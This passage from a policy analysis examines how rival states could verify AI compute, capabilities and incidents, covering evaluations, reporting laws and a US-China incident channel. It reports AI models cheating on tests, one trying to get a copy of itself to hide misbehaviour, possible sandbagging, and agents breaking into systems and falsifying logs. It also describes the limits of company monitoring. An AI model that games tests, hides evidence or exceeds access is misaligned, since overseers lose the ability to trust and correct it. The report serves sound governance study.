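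The studies agree that states could use staff reports first and would have to wait longer for secure new chips. Their estimates seem to differ most for devices outside the chip, partly because they cover different equipment. Harack and colleagues estimate several months for simple devices with narrow purposes, such as recording network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years for a processor that could monitor and restrict a chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. A prototype also takes less time than a working system. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

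All these estimates are expert judgements. Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford studies, and Aaron Scher to both the MIRI and Oxford studies. Baker also worked on the power simulations, and Gabriel Kulp, another contributor to the RAND study, worked on the current probe. People who design a system often know it best, but agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments would be.

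The experiments did not cover the most important conditions. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. A data centre may also smooth its power use with batteries or other equipment to protect the electricity grid, and this could erase the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The verifier could put a meter between that equipment and the chips, but would then need access further inside the building.

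No hostile state has tried to defeat this equipment. Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated operator full knowledge of the detector, but it had only a fixed set of disguises and did not adapt to the monitor. A government could spend years looking for weaknesses and combine several methods. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until they improve substantially, and they call for trials in working data centres and for independent teams to attack the equipment. They think devices that measure from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared compute, because those measurements are imprecise.

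Nobody has yet shown that rivals could trust the same complex processor. According to the network-device paper, a 2026 survey of ways to check chip manufacturing found that no single method would give enough assurance against a highly capable state. Splitters and separate computers reduce the need for such trust, but the rivals would still have to agree that no other connection left the building. The next step for power monitoring is simpler. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure the power that many chips use during real training, but they do not yet have the equipment.

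## How well capabilities can be measured and confirmed

Power meters and network taps may show that a data centre trained a model, but somebody has to test the model to find out what it can do. A treaty that refers to capabilities relies on both sides interpreting the test result the same way, and on at least the developer knowing what the model can do.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer may not know whether its AI has reached a capability threshold. The company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year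 earlier. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have been below or above the threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, this means AI alone accounts for a 1.8x speed-up, just short of the threshold. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed it.

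### From test results to a time horizon

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, score its attempts and combine the scores into a number. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system is predicted to complete with a given reliability. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes.

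METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at it. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, more than a hundred in all, which come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR connects the model to a harness, software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

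*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the reliability required. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the values from METR's data file. A company that wants to delegate work without checking it would care more about the 80% figure. An attacker who can keep trying might accept a 20% success rate, for which the same curve gives about 120 hours. That is far longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure, but a treaty about dangerous uses would need to account for rare successes as well as typical ones.

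### One model, three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

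| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

It is not obvious how to score an attempt in which a model cheats. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice also depends on the treaty's purpose. For a rule about cyberattacks, the parties may want to measure a model's ability to break into the test environment.

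METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A rival government would have little reason to accept those scores.

The uncertainty is large compared with the speed of progress. On the tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the interval from 5 to 40 hours covers about 13 months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours about 20 months.

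Even if a model doesn't cheat, a test must include some tasks the model cannot do in order to show where its abilities end. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the interval for METR's estimate as 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for models that have not changed. When METR switched to that set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

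### The same model with different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, to compare companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

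With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the other harness, it never scored below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none". More computing does not explain the difference, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. A treaty that banned models scoring above 65% on this test would have permitted Astra if it was tested with the Standard harness and banned it if it was tested with the other.

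ARC Prize has good reasons to report both results. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, while the Provider Adapter better shows what a well-equipped user could achieve, which is what matters for safety. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

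A model can also improve after its test without any further training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes such a gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. A declaration that was accurate when made could therefore be badly out of date within months.

### Tidy tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. Much of the work that would matter to a treaty, such as choosing a promising research direction, is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations,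 and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a similar impression. It estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A line through those two points reaches 50% success for tasks of a little over two hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

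Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI and METR used different tasks and estimated human times differently. But Naam is right that a time horizon of 12 hours on tidy tasks does not mean a model can do a day and a half of ordinary research. This weakens the case for treating time horizons as a direct measure of danger. It doesn't show that models are safe, since breaking into a computer can have a clear, checkable result.

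### When a poor result is deliberate

The errors described so far could happen even if everyone wanted an accurate answer. Results can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, or because a developer could submit a weaker version of its model or choose settings that limit its performance.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests developers would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether this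 has happened, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, even without deception. If a model fails all *N* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, the rate could still be 1%, and someone who made 500 attempts at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that users have the same tools as the testers, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much difference better tools can make. If the testers rule out cheating, a success is much stronger evidence because it shows that the model can do the task at least once.

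### Confirming a rival's result without seeing the model

Suppose one state wants to prove a test result to another without handing over its model. A procedure along the lines that Scher and Thiergart sketch might work as follows:

1. The owner calculates a hash of the weights and gives it to the other state before learning the test questions.
2. The owner loads the model, and the other state loads the questions, onto computers that both have helped to secure. The computers check the weights against the hash.
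3. The computers run the tests and release only the agreed result, such as a score.
4. The computers that later run the model for users prove that its weights have the same hash.

The owner could do the first step today on an ordinary computer. The next two steps require a secure area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Nvidia already offers a version of this, but like the other security features in today's chips, it may not withstand an attack by a hostile state. The neutral data centre described by Harack and colleagues would reduce the reliance on any single chip, but it is still only a proposal.

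The last step is the furthest from practical use between rivals. Every computer that ran the model would need similar protection, including those inside a military or intelligence agency. Even a harmless update would change the hash, so the parties would have to decide which changes require a new test. A matching hash would show that the owner uses the model it submitted, but the owner could still have a better one.

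A hash of a model's weights would not cover the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and settings used to run the model in a test. The parties could hash the harness too, but the owner could still choose one that lowered the model's score. If the other state supplied the harness instead, it would have to design one for a model it had never used, and the model might score low for that reason.

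Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. METR's staff read GPT-5.6 Sol's suspicious attempts before deciding how to score them, and their decision changed the model's measured time horizon by a factor of more than 20. Nobody could read the attempts if the computers released only a score. Inspectors could read them inside a secure building, but they might learn how the model reasons, and the owner's experts would see the other state's questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could run the evaluation. The two governments would then have to agree on how to test that system.

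### Who could do the testing

Private organisations get most of the detailed access, and developers decide how much to give. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised something similar. Six companies, including Google and Meta, also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which differ considerably from those of other evaluations.

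| Evaluation | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and some internal information | OpenAI reviewed and approved the report |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto publication but can remove narrow categories of information |

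METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the June evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its November findings on the speed of research. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but readers still have to rely on its judgement. A foreign government might reasonably refuse to do so, especially because the developer chose the evaluator.

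Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's access to the company with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. The access is still valuable, because Anthropic's records included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

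Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third and fourth infeasible for now, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. An agreement between hostile governments would need the fourth level if it depended on the audit results being true.

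Britain and the United States have government institutes that test AI models, but Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and speed. The six companies that signed the White House agreement are all American, and METR is a Californian organisation, so an international agreement would also need testers whom China accepted and who had comparable access to Chinese developers.

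### What a treaty could ask for

A duty to test is realistic now. The parties would agree on the tasks, the harness, the amount of computing and the treatment of cheating, and developers would have to run the tests and keep the records. A developer could comply even if the result was wrong by a factor of eight, because its duty would be to run the test properly. The parties would also have to specify when tests must be repeated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a major new harness should require a new test, just as a new model does. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. That delay is manageable before a release but would be a burden after every update.

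Current evaluations could also support a warning trigger, a result that obliges a developer to notify the other side and run further tests. The parties could apply the trigger to the top of the confidence interval, so that uncertainty leads to a warning. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, would not have set off a 16-hour trigger, because their intervals end at 10.4 and 13.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have, since their intervals reach about 60 and 40 hours. A false alarm would lead to some extra tests and an awkward conversation between the parties. The trigger would still miss a model that deliberately did badly on the tests.

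A precise ceiling would be harder to apply. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 16 hours and used METR's central estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal if cheating counted as failure but illegal if it counted as success. Billions of dollars might depend on that choice, so the developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower estimate or make sure the model received it. Using the top of the confidence interval would remove some of the doubt, but it would also ban models that companies had released by early 2026, which governments might not accept.

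The parties could instead ban any model that is shown to complete a specified dangerous task, because success in a test is stronger evidence than failure. But this rule would catch only abilities that testers managed to bring out, and it would give developers a reason to supply models that fail. A government that wants a firm limit it can check has to use something easier to count, such as training compute, although compute only roughly indicates what a model can do.

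## What developers and governments report today

Regulators mostly lack the computing power to test leading models, so they rely on what developers report or voluntarily show them, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what their systems can do, and security reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses. Because a government can tell a rival only what it knows, an international exchange of information depends first on domestic law.

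### The laws compared

Three of the rules in the table are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump revoked the American federal order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom and how fast | Maximum penalty | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU: the model's existence and serious incidents | European Commission: two weeks for the model, "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mostly outside |
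| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days. Any suitable authority: 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Large developers send summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP: safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Largely as in California |
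| US federal order of 2023 (revoked) | Companies training or planning models above 10²⁶ FLOP: training, security and test results. Owners of very large clusters: location and computing power | Commerce Department: every quarter, under a proposed rule | $10,000 or a year in prison | Covered |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services that can influence opinion: details of the algorithm and a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China: assessment before launch | Fines or suspension of the service | Outside |

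The EU AI Act is the only law in force that requires developers to report a model because of the compute used to train it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will, so the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Most major companies have agreed to follow the code, according to Chatham House. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which is the AI a rival would most want to know about.

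The European duty also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The Commission therefore has a legal right, which the US government lacks, to receive notices about American models.

California's law counts the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into a foreign website and copied some files might not meet any of these conditions.

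California may forward its reports to the federal government but does not have to. Illinois has also enacted a reporting duty, in SB 315. But states do not conduct foreign policy, and a federal official who had to warn China about an incident might not know that a California state office already had a report on it.

The revoked federal order came closest to the declarations that a compute agreement would need, because it covered planned training runs, model security and the location of large clusters. But it required owners to report only clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. A site with 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 90 days without reaching that threshold. The developer would have had to report the run, but the owner would not have had to report the site, so the government could not have checked one report against the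 other. The Commerce Department also never completed the detailed rule on regular reports.

Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that whether China's rules apply depends mainly on whether a company provides generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind the service. Releasing a model's weights for others to download may not clearly count as providing a service, which is a large gap because Chinese developers publish so many of their models. The rules do not cover a laboratory that trains a model only for the state.

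Separate Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident and most other network operators four hours, much less time than California allows. But the rules deal mainly with damage to networks and data, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a model that escapes a test environment without causing damage. A framework backed by the Chinese government does mention models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, but Zhao points out that it is only guidance.

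Penalties vary even more than deadlines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. If the company thought California had a 30% chance of discovering an unreported incident, it would expect to pay at most $300,000 for not reporting it. Reporting the incident voluntarily could easily cost the company more by damaging its reputation.

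### Agents that never leave the company

The gaps in the law are widest for internal models, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers are handing their own research over to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that companies disclose how they use such agents voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company uses its own measures. The reports released with new models do not help much, because they describe one model at its public release and leave out how the company runs its research.

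In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. The company's automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week. Other software filters the flags, and people read about 50 of them, which should be among the most worrying. If a single incident produced 5,000 flags, reading them all at the usual pace would take 100 weeks. The company could presumably speed up in an emergency, though nobody has shown by how much. A developer can miss a reporting deadline because it has not yet noticed the incident.

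Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures that developers could report to their governments. One is the share of deliberately planted faults, such as a piece of sabotaged code, that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. The other is the time between an agent's action and a person correcting it. Both measures would suit an international agreement, because a developer could share the results without revealing how its models work. But staff who suspect a test may be more alert than usual, so the first measure would probably make the developer look better than it is. Apollo Research also tests companies' monitors and could gain work from a rule requiring these reports.

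### Four incidents and their delays

In 2026, AI agents from three American developers entered systems without permission or caused similar incidents, and outsiders often learned of this late.

| Incident | Date | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | In August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July |
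| Anthropic models and outside organisations, during evaluations | From April | By 30 July at the latest | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | By about 19 September at the latest | Google confirmed it around 19 September, after a press report |

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed before OpenAI told the government on 10 September. OpenAI found out what had happened sometime in August, after 44 to 74 days, and told the government 10 to 40 days later. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery would have expired before 10 September. A 15-day deadline might not have, because a discovery on 31 August would have given OpenAI until 15 September. Neither deadline would have shortened the first six weeks or more, before OpenAI knew.

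Companies can find out about incidents much faster. In another incident, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after another two and a half hours. This is only one case, described by the company itself, but it suggests that the long delays come partly from activity that monitors don't cover.

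Nearly 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the attack by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese state company, Beijing would have known about the attack for four days before Washington had an explanation from OpenAI to send.

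Like the smuggling cases, these four are known only because someone noticed and reported them, so they cannot show how often such incidents happen. They may also make delays look shorter than they are, because the slowest disclosures are still to come. If delays were spread evenly between zero and 12 months, the June incidents already public by December would have an average delay of three months, while the average for all June incidents would be six.

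The absence of Chinese companies from the table is equally uninformative. Outsiders revealed two of the four incidents, one by the victim and one by the press, and Chinese journalists have much less freedom to expose a national champion. A country with better monitoring and stricter reporting laws may also appear to have more incidents, so a high count is not in itself evidence of bad conduct.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

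US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. He excluded chip export controls from the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments issued almost identical announcements (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

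Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would be for serious incidents, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". When the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

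The main addition in November was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Its scope is unclear because Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might violate the first wording but not the second. Neither government included the understanding in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it.

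None of these statements includes a contact point for the incident channel, a definition of an incident or an opening date. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The talks continued even though the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures.

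Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers for a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover incidents like the breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian portal if they crossed the border between the two countries, but Chan's might cover neither. Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages and reveal less, but the governments would have little practice using the channel before a crisis.

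### What the two governments would have to send

Even with a definition, the channel might carry little information. Lizzi C. Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel needs.

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Trump administration has created a Super Intelligence Force, which is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and attacks. The Force is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations.

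China's government has broad powers over technology companies but divides responsibility for AI among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and other bodies. Some of these bodies lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. An incident could therefore reach an office that has the power to act but cannot judge how serious the incident is.

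Lee and Hedlin recommend that the United States make its testing policy public and binding, and let an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors so that they don't depend on the companies they examine. They recommend that China connect its regulators with its technical experts and consider a review like the one the Super Intelligence Force is carrying out. Triolo also thinks domestic measures must come first, with each government needing a domestic reporting requirement before the two can agree on when to notify each other.

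The argument is convincing for incidents that only the developer can see, such as a model that tampers with its own safety tests. It is weaker for break-ins, because the victim may notice them and either government can then ask the other for an explanation. Companies can also volunteer information, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A channel could start with voluntary reports, but each company would decide what to tell its government and when.

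### The White House accord as a reporting instrument

Four days after announcing the channel, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. The accord is one page long, and in its central sentence the signatories state that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only at the end of the accord, where the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

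The accord does less to inform the government than any of the laws in the table. The companies commit to finding and fixing safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin note that they need not notify a regulator and face no deadline. Nothing in the accord is legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". Even if all six companies complied fully, the US government might still have no information to pass on to China.

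The accord could help indirectly. Auditors inside the companies may discover incidents that the staff have missed, which would shorten the delay before discovery, something a reporting deadline cannot do. Congress or the administration could later require the same auditors to inform a federal agency. American law already requires the government's agreements with foreign investors to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the former official's view, the accord contains ideas that could meet this standard but leaves others to create the conditions for meeting it.

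### Starting with notification alone

The case for starting with incident notices is that rivals can exchange them without trusting each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries need only accept that they share a vulnerability. Named contacts, agreed classes of incident and an emergency procedure could then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Incident notices also don't require giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept checks that involve such access.

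A country may gain by sending notices even if it receives none. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese network, and there is a 10% chance that Beijing treats this as an attack and responds in a way that does 100 units of harm to the United States. If a prompt and believable notice lowers that chance to 4%, it reduces the expected harm by 6 units. Even if the notice gives away secrets worth 2 units, the United States is still better off.

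Making the notice believable is harder, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A notice is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has detected anything, since a real attacker would ruin its own operation by sending it. But the government can send one that early only if the company tells it within hours or days. In the Medicare case, the company itself did not know for at least six weeks.

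The record of earlier hotlines is also discouraging. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that both countries could easily set up a notification system but questioned whether they would use it effectively. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would be an easy way to find out, since a government that ignored those would be unlikely to answer in an emergency.

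### The objection that China would exploit any agreement

Some American critics reject even modest cooperation of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international rules on AI because it intends to break them. Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. Like Koonin, they expect only democracies to obey, because the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign and inspectors would have nothing to count.

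They want the United States to rely on chokepoints instead, denying China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and expertise for as long as possible. They cite estimates that this advantage will last five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's point about unequal enforcement is a serious objection to any agreement that limits development. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a determined government can hide when nobody checks its promises. But their claim that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings" is hard to reconcile with the export controls they favour, which would have to cover cloud access and even chips already in circulation. The United States could not enforce such controls without knowing roughly where the chips were and who was using them. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that imperfect controls still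 slow a rival down, while an imperfect treaty also restrains the side that obeys it. That distinction is fair, but to make it they would have to accept that some of the relevant facts can be checked.

One of their historical examples also suggests that information alone is not enough. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better reporting would not have helped.

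Dodge and Hochberg published their article in July 2026, before the incident channel existed, and most of their reasons do not apply to the channel. A duty to report accidents does not slow research or require giving up an export control. At present, it would not bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones either, because the US government has no federal reporting law to enforce.

China could still exploit the channel in other ways. It could learn from American notices which defences had failed while keeping its own incidents secret. To limit this risk, American notices could state which system an agent had entered, when, and whether the developer had stopped it, without explaining how it got in. China could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the United States would need to keep its own evidence and treat a Chinese notice as a claim to investigate. Finally, China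 could threaten to leave the dialogue unless the United States relaxed its chip controls. That risk depends on whether the United States continues to keep chip controls out of the talks, as Bessent did when he first proposed the alert system.
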